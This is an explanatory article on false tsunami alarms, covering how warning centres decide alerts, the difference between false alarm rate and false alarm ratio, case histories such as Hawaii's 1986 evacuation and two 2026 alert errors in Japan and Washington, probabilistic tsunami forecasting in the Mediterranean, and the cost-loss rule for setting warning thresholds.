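# False tsunami alarms, and how to judge warnings of disasters that do not happen

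## What is a false tsunami alarm, and how common are they?

A false tsunami alarm is a warning after which no wave of the announced size arrives. A tsunami is a series of long waves caused by the sudden displacement of a large body of water, usually by an undersea earthquake. The waves can cross an ocean within a day and kill people thousands of kilometres from where they started, so many coastal countries rely on warning centres that monitor earthquakes around the clock and alert the coasts at risk. Most of their warnings are false alarms. The sea rises by half a metre at most, and sometimes not at all, and the people who left for high ground go home.

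False alarms cost money, and many officials fear that they also reduce trust, but missed tsunamis kill people. Bernard and Titov (2015), in *Evolution of tsunami warning systems and products*, estimate that about 60,000 people and $4 billion in assets are exposed to tsunamis each year. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 200,000 people on coasts that had no warning system. Warning centres try to avoid both errors, often with only minutes to decide.

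### From earthquake to evacuation order

Most dangerous tsunamis begin at subduction zones, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. The fault between the plates sticks and strain builds up until the fault gives way, and a stretch of seafloor jumps or drops. This moves the water above, and the disturbance spreads outwards as waves. According to a 1999 article by Frank González, a tsunami researcher at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), these waves can travel at more than 700 kilometres an hour in the deep ocean. They usually pass unnoticed there because they are less than a few metres high and hundreds of kilometres long. Near the shore the waves slow and bunch together, and they grow higher because the same energy is concentrated in less water. Two or three metres of run-up is typically enough to do damage.

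The height of the wave depends on how far the seafloor moved up or down, and over what area. Seismometers do not measure either directly. Soon after an earthquake, scientists can determine its location, depth and magnitude and the orientation of the fault, but González counted at least ten quantities that a model needs to calculate the tsunami's initial height. Modellers have to estimate the rest. He wrote that their first simulations were often too low, sometimes by a factor of five or ten.

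An earthquake's magnitude alone is a weak guide to whether it will cause a damaging tsunami. The National Research Council's *Tsunami Warning and Preparedness* (2011) gives a rule of thumb that an earthquake must exceed magnitude 7 to cause a damaging tsunami nearby and magnitude 8 to cause one far away. Many earthquakes above those magnitudes cause no damaging tsunami. On 17 July 1998, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake 20 kilometres off Papua New Guinea produced waves of up to 15 metres that killed more than 2,200 people. On 5 December 2024, a magnitude 7 earthquake about 40 miles off northern California triggered a tsunami warning, but the waves barely exceeded two inches, according to Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025).

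Two federal centres issue tsunami warnings in the United States, one in Palmer, Alaska, and one in Ewa Beach, Hawaii. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that staff first analyse the seismic data and, if a local tsunami looks possible, issue a warning on that evidence alone. In 2005 this took the two centres between four and a half and six and a half minutes on average. Staff then watch coastal gauges and pressure sensors on the deep seafloor to find out whether a tsunami exists, and cancel the warning if it does not. Meanwhile, the warning goes to weather service offices and state emergency managers, who pass it on to counties and towns.

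Local officials, not the warning centres, order and manage evacuations and declare the all-clear, and they can decide not to act on a warning. On 14 June 2005, after a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off northern California, the Alaska centre issued a warning for the whole coast from Vancouver Island to the Mexican border. An emergency manager in southern California knew that any wave would take hours to reach the area. The manager phoned colleagues farther north, learned that no destructive tsunami had formed, and did not evacuate anyone. State and local officials still counted the warning as a false alarm because it had covered far more coast than it needed to.

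### Four outcomes and four rates

Every occasion on which a centre might warn ends in one of four ways.

| | Damaging tsunami arrives | No damaging tsunami arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Centre warns** | Hit (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| **Centre does not warn** | Missed event (*c*) | Correct silence (*d*) |

The tsunami that killed 159 people in Hawaii on 1 April 1946, when the islands had no warning system, was a missed event. A tsunami also counts as missed if the warning is far too weak, as Japan's first warning was in March 2011. An example of a correct silence came on 15 October 2006, when a magnitude 6.7 earthquake shook Honolulu and knocked out its electricity. The earthquake fell short of the threshold for a tsunami warning, according to *Lessons Learned from past Tsunamis*, a set of training slides by McCreery, Weinstein and Kong (2025). One lesson in the slides is that people who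 have felt the ground shake want to hear that no wave is coming.

Four measures follow from the table:

- The **hit rate** is the share of damaging tsunamis that the centre warned of, *a* / (*a* + *c*).
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of harmless occasions on which it warned anyway, *b* / (*b* + *d*).
- The **false alarm ratio** is the share of its warnings that turned out false, *b* / (*a* + *b*).
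- The **base rate** is the share of all occasions that really were dangerous, (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).

The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio have the same numerator but very different values, and officials and journalists often confuse them. The rate depends on how often the centre correctly issues no warning, which almost nobody outside the centre notices. The ratio better reflects the public's experience, because people remember the warnings they heard.

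Suppose that 1,000 earthquakes might threaten a certain coast and that 20 of them really do, a base rate of 2%. Suppose also that the warning centre is good at its job, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It warns of 19 of the 20 dangerous earthquakes and wrongly warns of 49 of the 980 harmless ones. So the coast hears 68 warnings, and 49 of them, or 72%, are false.

Now halve the base rate and leave the centre exactly as it was. Of 1,000 earthquakes 10 are dangerous, and the centre can expect to catch 9.5 of them. The 990 harmless ones bring 49.5 false warnings. The false alarm ratio climbs to about 84%, although the instruments and the staff are no worse than before. In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *p*,

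false alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*).

When *p* is small, harmless earthquakes far outnumber dangerous ones, so raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% in the original example lowers the false alarm ratio only from 72% to 71%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% lowers the ratio to 34%, but that requires correctly judging 99 of every 100 harmless earthquakes within a few minutes, using evidence that gives little information about the seafloor.

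A high proportion of false warnings is weak evidence of incompetence, because even an excellent centre would have one if tsunamis were rare on the coast it served. Telling a good centre from a poor one requires the false alarm rate and the hit rate. Calculating these means also counting the times the centre correctly issued no warning and the tsunamis it failed to warn about.

### What people call a false alarm

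The box marked "false alarm" holds at least three different things, with different causes and different remedies.

Often a real tsunami arrives but is too small to do damage. The warning centres dislike hearing this called a false alarm. McCreery and colleagues advise officials to call it a "non-destructive tsunami" instead, because a tsunami did arrive. *Don't be complacent these alerts aren't false alarms* (Wiens, 2025), by Honolulu Civil Beat's deputy ideas editor, makes a similar plea to the public. They have a point, because the forecasters were right that a tsunami was coming, though wrong about its size, and a wave that floods nothing can still endanger people in the water. When the tsunami of 4 October 1994 reached Hawaii, several hundred surfers were in the water because the day was sunny, the surf was rising and the schools had closed for the warning.

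But a tsunami warning is a forecast of a harmful wave, and people shut their businesses because they expect harm. In *Tsunami warnings are triggering mass evacuations across the Pacific* (Interaksyon, 2025), Milad Haghani and Zahra Shahhoseini, who study evacuations and public health, define a false alarm as a warning after which no hazardous waves arrive. This definition is broader and more natural, and it counts warnings followed by a non-destructive tsunami as false alarms. Excluding these warnings would make the record look better without improving the forecasts.

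At other times there is little or no tsunami. After the Californian earthquake of June 2005, experts disagreed about how quickly the centre could have cancelled its warning. The two sides of the fault had slid past each other horizontally, which lifts little water. Seismologists from state agencies and the US Geological Survey told GAO that this should have allowed the centre to cancel within minutes, but it took over an hour. The weather service, which runs the centres, replied that horizontal earthquakes can also cause tsunamis by setting off undersea landslides, so staff should not cancel on seismic evidence alone. In practice, the distinction between this kind of case and a non-destructive tsunami is unclear. For example, Berkeley Science Review wrote that there was no tsunami in December 2024, then gave the height of the waves in the next sentence.

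The remaining kind of false alarm comes from somebody pressing the wrong button or software doing something its designers did not intend, not from anything happening in the sea. Two such errors happened within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

### Two errors in the machinery

At about 12:40 p.m. on 16 October 2026, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued an earthquake early warning for a wide area from northern to central Japan. The warning was for shaking, not a tsunami, but the same agency runs both services. Its early warning system detects the first faint tremors of an earthquake and automatically estimates its location, its magnitude and how hard the ground will shake. If the forecast is severe enough, a public alert goes out. According to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026), the system had computed a magnitude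 of 9.9 and forecast shaking of intensity 7, the top of the Japanese scale. No earthquake on record has reached 9.9. Alarms went off on millions of phones, as CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) described, and some trains were disrupted.

The actual earthquake had magnitude 6.9 and struck about 160 kilometres beneath Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The strongest shaking in Japan was intensity 1, in the city of Hakodate. The agency cancelled the alert after eight minutes and apologised the same day. It had never before cancelled a public warning of this kind, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026).

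A month later the agency explained the error, and News On Japan summarised the findings in *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. The system should use a single epicentre to calculate both the magnitude and the expected shaking, but a programming defect let the two calculations use different epicentres. Separately, a mistake during a system update caused the magnitude calculation to include distant sources it was designed to exclude. The agency had repaired both faults by 17 November.

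Human error caused the false alarm in Washington State. At around 7 p.m. on Sunday 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off the Aleutian Islands of Alaska, and the weather service issued a tsunami warning for that area but none for Washington. The message reached the state's Alert and Warning Center, where staff set off the tsunami sirens along the whole Washington coast. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) describes a hill in the town of Ilwaco filling with cars, and reports gridlock and minor collisions. The state agency took responsibility the next day. Its spokesperson, Karina Shagren, wrote that well-meaning staff had seen the warning and activated the sirens "before fully understanding the warning". Dave Snider of the National Tsunami Warning Center, the federal centre in Palmer, said "we are not pushing buttons that activate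 sirens". County officials tried to find out more, but there was no information to find because there was no threat.

The National Tsunami Warning Center's *Public Tsunami Message Number 4* (2026) cancelled the remaining alert for the Aleutians at 9 p.m. Washington time. It reported that no destructive tsunami had been recorded and that the US west coast was in no danger. There were arguably two false alarms that evening, depending on whose messages one counts. The Aleutians had an ordinary warning, based on thin early evidence, and no damaging wave came. The federal centre correctly issued no warning for Washington, but anyone living in Ilwaco had every reason to count a false alarm.

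A centre that warns less readily will issue fewer warnings for non-destructive tsunamis, but sooner or later it will miss a destructive one. Errors of this sort are different, because fixing a software defect doesn't add that risk. A human check is harder to add in Japan's case, since an earthquake early warning is useful only in the seconds before the shaking, and checking each alert would use up those seconds. Staff in Washington did have time to read the message. According to an analysis the state had recently published, even a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, which is closer than the Aleutians, would leave the coast more than three hours before the first waves.

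### Hawaii's record and the 75% figure

Hawaii has had a tsunami warning system for longer than almost anywhere else, and its position in the middle of the Pacific exposes it to tsunamis from every side. The US government set up the system in the late 1940s in response to the 1946 tsunami disaster. Destructive tsunamis followed in 1952, 1957, 1960 and 1964, and Schmidt (2016), in *Benchmarks*, writes that the system accurately predicted the arrival times in Hawaii each time. Even so, 61 people died in the town of Hilo in 1960. The sirens had sounded almost four hours ahead, but some residents ignored them and others came back after a small first wave.

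After that, evacuations or closures in 1986 and 1994 were followed by harmless waves. In February 2010, after an earthquake in Chile, officials ordered 40,000 to 50,000 people out of flood-prone parts of the island of Hawaii, but the waves were smaller than forecast. The March 2011 warning, after the great Japanese earthquake, proved correct. Water flooded roads and hotel lobbies, severely damaged parts of Kona and reached two metres on Maui. Hawaii evacuated again in July 2025, after the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka.

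None of this is surprising, because most tsunamis that reach Hawaii do no significant damage. Schmidt counts more than 100 recorded there since the early 1800s, of which 16 did. Roughly five in six did not, regardless of how well anyone forecast them.

The most often quoted figure is that 75% of tsunami warnings are false. González, writing for NOAA in 1999, said that "an unacceptable 75 percent false-alarm rate has prevailed since the 1950s", but did not give a count of warnings. Early in 2005, after the Indian Ocean disaster, AP's *False Alarms Plague Pacific Tsunami System* repeated the figure as an estimate for the whole Pacific system. Training slides by McCreery and colleagues make a similar but narrower claim, that three of four evacuations in Hawaii were for non-destructive tsunamis. They list this among the lessons of 1986.

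Both González and AP call the figure a false alarm rate, but it is a false alarm *ratio*. A false alarm rate of 75% would mean that the centre issued warnings after three of every four harmless earthquakes, or 735 false warnings in the example of 1,000 earthquakes. With that example's base rate and hit rate, a false alarm ratio of 75% corresponds to a false alarm rate of just under 6%.

The 75% figure is also probably based on a small number of warnings. GAO counts four destructive tsunamis that reached Hawaii from distant sources between 1946 and 2006. If the system warned ahead of all four, 75% implies about 16 warnings, 12 of them false. This is a rough estimate and the real list may differ, but with so few warnings, one more correct warning among the 16 would have lowered the figure to 69%.

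González attributed the 75% figure to the limits of the instruments. Seismometers measure earthquakes, and tide gauges detect a tsunami only when it is close to a shore, so nobody could tell whether a dangerous wave was crossing the open ocean toward a distant coast. The figure therefore describes a system that lacked deep-ocean sensors for most of its history, and it is a poor guide to warnings issued today.

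GAO found a worse record for the whole country over a later period. Between 1982 and 2006 the centres issued 16 warnings to states, most of them for local tsunamis, and no destructive tsunami reached US shores after any of them, a false alarm ratio of 100%. GAO also describes a destructive tsunami within those years, at Skagway, Alaska, in November 1994, so none of the 16 warnings was for Skagway. A landslide and the wave it raised killed one person there and did $25 million of damage. A system that relies on detecting earthquakes is poorly suited to catching tsunamis caused by landslides, and we can't infer much about the hit rate from one missed event. Over the 24 years the centres had 16 false alarms, no hits and at least one miss, but it is hard to judge a warning system by its results when the events are this rare.

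### The evacuation of 7 May 1986

The standard example of a costly false alarm began with a magnitude 8.0 earthquake in the Aleutians. McCreery and colleagues give the same magnitude for the April 1946 earthquake, which was also in the Aleutians, so anyone who knew only the location and size had good reason to fear a repeat. The state government sent everyone home at once, which caused a massive traffic jam on the coast when the tsunami was due. The tsunami arrived when forecasters had predicted but caused no flooding.

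González put the cost of the 1986 evacuation at more than $30 million in lost salaries and business revenue. The tsunami researcher Daniel Walker told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1999) that "a false warning" costs Hawaii about $30 million, without specifying a year. AP also gave $30 million as the estimated cost of an evacuation in 1994. The two evacuations may have cost the same, but it seems likelier that one estimate was reused for several events. Haghani and Shahhoseini, in Interaksyon, put the cost of the 1986 evacuation at A$63 million, roughly US$40 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate, and do not explain the difference.

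The state of Hawaii made a separate, higher estimate. GAO cites it as $58.2 million for a false alarm in 1996, or about $71 million in 2006 dollars. GAO writes that an evacuation "would have cost" that much, so the figure seems to be a calculation for an evacuation that did not take place. Inflation alone would have raised the 1986 figure of $30 million to only about $43 million by 1996, so the state must have counted more people, more business or more kinds of loss. According to AP, Hawaii saved $68 million when forecasters withdrew a warning in November 2003. That is almost exactly the 1996 figure in 2003 prices, and is probably the same estimate.

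A statewide evacuation of Hawaii seems to have cost between $30 million and $70 million in the prices of the time. This range rests on two estimates, though press coverage might suggest five or six. Lost revenue probably overstates the loss, since some of the shopping and work will have happened later in the week. But none of these figures includes the risk that the evacuation created. If the waves of 1986 had been as high as those of 1946, they would have reached the coast while its roads were full of cars. Hawaii afterwards told people to stay put unless they were inside the evacuation zone, and to leave on foot if they were.

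## How does a warning centre turn an uncertain forecast into an alert?

A warning centre has to choose an alert level before anyone knows how big the tsunami will be, or whether there is one. Its staff follow a rule that officials set in advance, so that nobody has to debate the decision while the waves are travelling. Given the same readings, one commonly used rule can put most of a coastline on alert while another puts almost none of it on alert.

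### The first fifteen minutes

Issuing tsunami warnings is hard in the Mediterranean because tsunamis there always start fairly close to some coast and often reach it within minutes. *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for early warning* (Selva, Lorito and colleagues, 2021) describes the timetable that centres in the region follow. Three to eight minutes after an earthquake, the centre has a first estimate of the magnitude and of the hypocentre, the point underground where the fault began to slip. The first alert should go out 10 to 15 minutes after the earthquake, which leaves only a few minutes for calculation.

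The estimates of the earthquake's magnitude and depth are both rough. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so an error of 0.2 in magnitude is a twofold error in seismic moment, which is the product of the fault's area, the distance it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. The depth estimate may also be wrong by enough to matter, because a deep rupture lifts the seafloor less than a shallow one.

The centre also does not know which way the fault runs, whether its two sides moved up and down or slid past each other, or whether most of the slip happened near the seafloor. Without the fault's direction, it cannot tell which coast is in most danger, because a tsunami sends most of its energy out at right angles to the fault. The earthquake's final size can also be unclear while the fault is still breaking. Henneking, Kutschera and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting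 in Cascadia from sparse offshore pressure observations*, simulated two earthquakes off the Pacific Northwest, one that broke the whole plate margin and one that broke part of it. The two produced similar signals for the first two minutes.

Seismologists can work out the fault's orientation later, and gauges eventually record any tsunami. Hawaii can usually wait for some of this information, because waves from Chile or Japan take hours to arrive. A town 30 kilometres from the fault cannot wait, because the wave might come ashore before the centre has the information.

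### Tables, envelopes and best matches

Centres estimate the danger separately for many places along the coast. Protezione Civile, Italy's civil protection department, defines these forecast points as the places for which the centre estimates an alert level and the arrival time of the first wave. The Mediterranean system has three levels. In the version that Selva and colleagues use, a wave of less than 10 centimetres near the coast means Information, 10 to 50 centimetres means Advisory, and anything higher means Watch. (In the United States a watch ranks below a warning, but in the Mediterranean it is the top level.)

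The simplest rule is a **decision matrix**, a table that gives an alert level for each distance from the epicentre, based on the earthquake's magnitude and location. It is quick to use, and a duty officer can check it by eye. But it gives coasts at the same distance the same alert level, regardless of the direction of the fault or the shape of the seabed in between.

The other common rules rely on simulated tsunamis. Suppose five different ruptures fit the first readings of an earthquake, and the centre has simulated the wave each would send to one harbour. The numbers here are invented, and real sets of simulations are far larger.

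| Possible rupture | Probability | Wave at the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 cm |
| B | 30% | 8 cm |
| C | 20% | 20 cm |
| D | 7% | 40 cm |
| E | 3% | 90 cm |

A centre that uses the **best-matching scenario** picks the most likely rupture, A, and forecasts 4 centimetres, so the harbour gets an Information message and nobody evacuates. GDACS, a disaster alert service of the United Nations and the European Commission, uses a related shortcut, looking up a wave height in a database of more than 132,000 stored scenarios.

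A centre that uses an **envelope** bases its alert on the highest wave that any compatible rupture would cause. Here that is 90 centimetres, from E, so the centre puts the harbour on Watch. On a real coast, different ruptures may cause the highest waves at different harbours, so an envelope can describe a tsunami that no single earthquake could produce.

### The policy choice inside a safety factor

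Forecasters know that a best guess will often be too low, so many add a margin. They may multiply the forecast wave height by some number, or use a higher magnitude in the calculation than the one they measured. The envelope that Selva and colleagues tested, modelled on a method from Chile, adds 0.5 to the magnitude, which multiplies the seismic moment by more than five.

In the harbour example, the best guess is 4 centimetres. If the centre doubles this to 8 centimetres, it sends no alert, but if it triples it to 12, it issues an Advisory. The choice of factor reflects how much worse the centre thinks it is to miss a wave than to clear the harbour for nothing, so no measurement could show that three is right and two is wrong. Selva and colleagues argue that this is a decision for the public authorities, and that tsunami scientists have no special competence to make it.

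The one exception is when a centre's simulations run low by a known amount on average, as González found with his early models. Scaling up the forecast to correct that error is ordinary science. But if the factor also adds a safety margin, the centre cannot easily learn from its record, because when a wave arrives at a third of its forecast height, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or the margin was generous.

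Warning centres usually set their margins openly, under rules that national authorities have agreed to. But those rules take the form of a table or a multiplier, which doesn't show how often to expect a false alarm or a missed event. The Italian centre's matrix, for example, was less cautious than the one the wider Mediterranean system had originally adopted, and it would be hard to tell from the two tables how many more missed events that difference might cause.

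### Probabilistic forecasting, step by step

Selva and colleagues proposed keeping all the possible ruptures in the forecast, with their probabilities, and deciding how cautious to be only at the end. They call this probabilistic tsunami forecasting, and it is similar to a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain.

The centre begins with an ensemble, a large set of possible versions of the earthquake that has just happened. The ensemble for a magnitude 6.8 earthquake off Algeria in 2003, whose tsunami damaged harbours in the western Mediterranean, had about 15,000 members.

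Each member then gets a weight, which is the probability that it resembles the real earthquake. The weight is the product of three probabilities. Two measure how well the member's magnitude and location fit the live readings. The third covers everything the centre can't yet observe, such as the fault's direction and how it slipped, and comes from a long-term model of how faults in each part of the Mediterranean tend to move. In the Algerian case, the weights, calculated only from data that a centre would have had in the first minutes, correctly favoured a fault that sloped down to the south.

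The method next estimates the height of the wave that each member would send to each forecast point. Simulations follow the waves to where the sea is 50 metres deep, and a standard formula then multiplies the height there by the fourth root of 50, about 2.7, to estimate the height in water one metre deep. Because this estimate is crude, the method treats it as the middle of a range. The true height should lie within a factor of 2.7 above or below it roughly two times in three.

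The probability that the wave *X* at a given place exceeds some height *x* is then a weighted sum over all the members *sᵢ* of the ensemble:

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ Σ P(*X* > *x* | *sᵢ*) × P(*sᵢ*)

In the invented harbour, if the simulations were exact, the chance of a wave above 10 centimetres would be 30%, the combined weight of C, D and E, and the chance of one above 50 centimetres would be 3%. Accounting for the range of possible wave heights around each simulation raises these chances to about 44% and 10%. The rise from 3% to 10% is the more important one. Much of the danger comes from fairly ordinary ruptures whose waves turn out larger than the model predicted.

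Finally, the centre turns these probabilities into an alert level, based on the wave height at a percentile the authorities chose in advance. The 85th percentile, for example, is the height that the wave has an 85% chance of staying below. The harbour gets an Information message if the authorities chose the median, an Advisory if they chose the 85th percentile, and a Watch if they chose the 98th.

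The percentile a centre chooses sets the probability at which it warns. If it issues a Watch when the 98th percentile of the forecast is above 50 centimetres, it does so whenever the chance of a wave that high is more than 2%. The sensible percentile depends on how disruptive it is to act and how much harm the action prevents, so it may differ from one user to another. A railway that can halt its trains for ten minutes might reasonably act on a lower probability than a mayor who would have to empty a town.

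The method is fast enough to use only because most of the computing happens beforehand. With stored simulations, the prototype took less than two minutes. Running about 38,000 simulations from scratch for a single earthquake used about 3,200 graphics processors, according to *Probabilistic Tsunami Forecasting (PTF) for Early Warning and Rapid Post Event Assessment*, a description of the service by the European supercomputing project ChEESE.

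The centre can also revise the weights as evidence comes in. Cordrie, Selva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamic management of uncertainty in rapid tsunami forecasting* for the 2010 Chilean earthquake and for real and synthetic earthquakes in the Mediterranean. The forecasts stayed accurate and generally became less uncertain. Nearby wave measurements helped more than learning the fault's orientation.

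The science still involves some judgement, because somebody has to decide how wide the range around each simulation should be. In the invented harbour, this choice can more than triple the calculated chance of a high wave. But observations can show that the choice is wrong, which they cannot do for a safety factor.

### The test on thirteen earthquakes

Selva and colleagues tested the method on all twelve Mediterranean earthquakes for which the Italian centre had sent alert messages since 2015, plus the Algerian one. Instruments or surveyors recorded a tsunami after six of the thirteen. The forecasts passed the statistical tests, but this is fairly weak evidence because there were few gauges, the waves were mostly small, and a test with little data seldom rejects anything. Only two of the earthquakes, both in 2020, happened after the system was in place and so gave a blind test.

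They then compared the alert level that each rule would have given with the level that matched the observed wave. The figures are average percentages of the forecast points where a comparison was possible. The shares of correct levels for the matrix, the envelope and the 99th percentile, and the share of levels that were too high for the best match, were calculated by subtraction.

| Rule | Correct level | Level too high | Level too low |
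|---|---|---|---|
| Decision matrix or envelope | about 42% | about 55% | about 3% |
| Best-matching scenario | about 86% | about 3% | 11% |
| Probabilistic, median | about 85% | under 1% | 14% |
| Probabilistic, 99th percentile | about 46% | 53% | under 1% |

Moving from the median to the 99th percentile removes nearly all the misses but over-warns at about half the points. The older rules lie at or near the two ends of this range. Selva and colleagues describe the 99th percentile as more cautious than the matrix and the envelope, with more false alarms, but in their rounded figures it had slightly fewer misses and false alarms than either. Thirteen earthquakes are too few to give much weight to a gap of two percentage points.

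These percentages are shares of all points, whereas a false alarm ratio counts only the points that received an alert. If the matrix gave 55 of 100 points too high a level, all 55 had an alert, but an unknown number of the other 45 may have had one too. The false alarm ratio could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

The 86% for the best-matching scenario is also less impressive than it looks. Every point in the "too low" column had a wave of at least 10 centimetres, so the median's 14% in that column means that at least 14% of points had one. A centre that never issued an alert would therefore have been right at up to 86% of points. If the real share of points with such waves was close to 14%, the median and the best match were hardly more accurate than issuing no alerts, and they missed most of the places that had these waves.

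The Algerian tsunami rose higher in the harbours of the Balearic Islands than the typical forecast, probably because the basins and harbours amplified the waves. Simulations on a coarse grid cannot reproduce this amplification. The waves still fell within the upper tail of the probabilistic forecast, so a centre would have needed to use a high percentile instead of a best guess to give the islands roughly the right alert level.

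### Samos, 30 October 2020

One of the two blind tests was a magnitude 7.0 earthquake near the Greek island of Samos and the Turkish city of Izmir. Its tsunami had a maximum run-up of about 3.8 metres. The test also exposed a weakness of decision matrices. The Italian centre's matrix has a boundary at exactly magnitude 7, and the estimates in the first minutes varied around that value. Their uncertainty range was about 6.8 to 7.2, a fourfold range in seismic moment.

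Just below the boundary, the matrix would have put 297 forecast points on alert, 29 of them on Watch. Just above it, 1,107 points would have been on alert, with the same 297 all on Watch and 810 points farther away on Advisory. A difference of 0.1 in the estimate, far less than the seismologists could resolve, would have determined whether distant coasts received any alert.

The probabilistic forecast hardly changes in such a case because it already includes earthquakes of magnitude 6.9 and 7.1, and a small shift in the central estimate only slightly changes their weights. The last step still has a sharp cutoff, since each probability is either above the threshold or not. But the points with probabilities near the threshold will be scattered along the coast, so a small change in magnitude moves some of them across it rather than several hundred at once.

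### The method goes into use

In 2021 no tsunami warning centre used a formal probabilistic method, according to Selva and colleagues. Italy's centre seems to be the first to adopt one. It has used the method since 5 October 2026 to estimate the waves after earthquakes in the Mediterranean, Adnkronos reported in *Operativo il sistema PTF dell'INGV, premiato a HPCwire, per la previsione probabilistica* (2026). Tonini, Volpe and colleagues, in *Probabilistic tsunami forecasting for earthquakes at global scale* (2026), ran a prototype for the whole world on the great earthquakes in Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011. The prototype has to simulate each tsunami on the spot and needs dedicated supercomputers.

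The authorities were left to choose the percentile, as the method's inventors had wanted. Italy's civil protection department asked the National Major Risks Commission, a body of experts that advises the government, to recommend one. TOWS-WG's *NEAMTWS SOPs for Tsunamis Generated by Volcanos* (2026), slides for a UNESCO working group that met in March, gives the 98th percentile. If the live system uses that setting, Italy issues an alert wherever the chance of a wave above 10 centimetres is more than 2%. If the probabilities are well calibrated, a town where the chance is just over 2% will see such a wave in about one of every 50 alerts, and the rest will be false alarms.

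The first live case came within three weeks, when a magnitude 5.5 earthquake struck under the southern Tyrrhenian Sea, north of Sicily, at 12:19 on 23 October. The alert for Sicily was orange, the Italian centre's colour for an Advisory, and Caridi reported that the authorities ordered school evacuations (*Terremoto nel Tirreno, scatta l'allerta maremoto arancione in Sicilia*, 2026). Across the strait, Reggio Calabria had only a green notice, but the city still banned people from the shore until 17:00 (Caridi, *Terremoto 5.5 nel Tirreno, il Comune di Reggio Calabria dopo l'allarme tsunami*, 2026).

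The centre cancelled the alert the same day. Raso (2026), in *Terremoto nel Tirreno*, called this a successful debut. It may have been successful as practice in issuing and withdrawing an alert, but it provides little evidence about whether the 98th percentile is a good choice. The twelve recent earthquakes in the published test all had first magnitude estimates of 6.0 or more, so the test is only a limited guide to an earthquake this small.

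### Misses that no threshold can prevent

A lower threshold would catch more of the tsunamis that a centre considers and then judges too unlikely or too small to warn about, but it would not help with a tsunami that the centre had no reason to consider.

On the evening of 22 December 2018 a large part of Anak Krakatau, a volcanic island between Java and Sumatra, slid into the sea. Waves reached both coasts within about half an hour and killed more than 400 people. Indonesia's warning system depended on detecting earthquakes, and there had been no large one, so no warning went out. Officials at first told the public that the water was a high tide.

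The probabilistic method would not have helped either. It adds up the probabilities from a list of possible earthquakes, which does not include volcanic collapses, so the forecast gives a collapse zero probability whichever percentile the authorities choose. Selva and colleagues point out that the same equation could in principle cover other causes, but centres find it much harder to get the necessary facts about a landslide or an eruption within minutes, and scientists know less about the range of possible events.

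The figures from the thirteen earthquakes therefore don't measure this kind of miss. The sample consisted almost entirely of events that had already triggered a message from the centre, so it could not have included a tsunami without an earthquake. The centre could miss every volcanic tsunami and still have a miss rate of under 1% on such a sample.

The 1998 earthquake off Papua New Guinea was large enough for a warning centre to notice, but most researchers think the worst waves came from an undersea landslide that the earthquake set off. A very cautious rule might have produced an alert for the nearest villages, but it would have been responding to the earthquake rather than the landslide, and its forecast would probably have been far below the 15 metres that arrived.

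To detect tsunamis that are not caused by earthquakes, a centre needs instruments that respond to other signals. In 2002 the Italian volcano Stromboli caused a tsunami, which Selva (2021) lists among the "atypical" events that Italians still remember vividly. The slides from March 2026 describe a separate warning system for the island, with two cabled buoys and two beacons on the way, and procedures for its messages still in preparation. Other regions are at an earlier stage. The Pacific countries have a task team on tsunamis from volcanoes, according to ICG/PTWS's *Report of WG 2 Tsunami Detection, Warning and Dissemination* (2025), and CAT-INGV reported that the Mediterranean system has set up a working group on tsunamis that do not come from earthquakes.

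Each of these systems will need its own threshold. Storms and passing ships also move the buoys beside a volcano, so their operators have to decide how large a disturbance should trigger the sirens. Stromboli is a small island with the volcano at its centre, so residents would have only a few minutes to act, and staff would have even less time to check the signal.

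## How likely must a disaster be before a warning is worth its cost?

For about a century, meteorologists have had a simple rule that sets the threshold for a warning by comparing the cost of acting with the harm that acting prevents. The rule implies that many warnings of a rare and terrible event will be false even when the threshold is set correctly, provided that false alarms do little harm.

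### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a governor has to decide whether to evacuate a coast. Evacuating costs *C* whether or not a tsunami arrives. Not evacuating costs nothing if no tsunami arrives, but if one does, the coast suffers a loss *L* that evacuation would have prevented.

| | Tsunami arrives | No tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| **Evacuate** | *C* | *C* |
| **Do nothing** | *L* | 0 |

If the probability of a tsunami is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Evacuating is the cheaper choice when *C* is less than that, which means when

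*p* > *C*/*L*.

The fraction on the right is the **cost-loss ratio**. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the idea to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings.

Suppose an evacuation costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $5 billion, so the cost-loss ratio is 1%. If the governor evacuates on 100 occasions when the chance of a tsunami is 2%, the total cost is $5 billion. On average, two tsunamis arrive and the evacuations prevent $10 billion of loss. The other 98 evacuations are false alarms. If the chance is just above 1%, about 99 in 100 evacuations are false alarms, but evacuating every time still prevents slightly more loss than it costs.

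If a centre warns whenever the danger is at least 1%, its false alarm ratio over its whole record will be lower than 99%, because it also warns when the danger is much greater than 1%. If its forecasts are well calibrated, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, the false alarm ratio equals one minus the average probability at which it warned. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, work out a case in which every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. With a threshold of 1%, just under half of the warnings would then be false.

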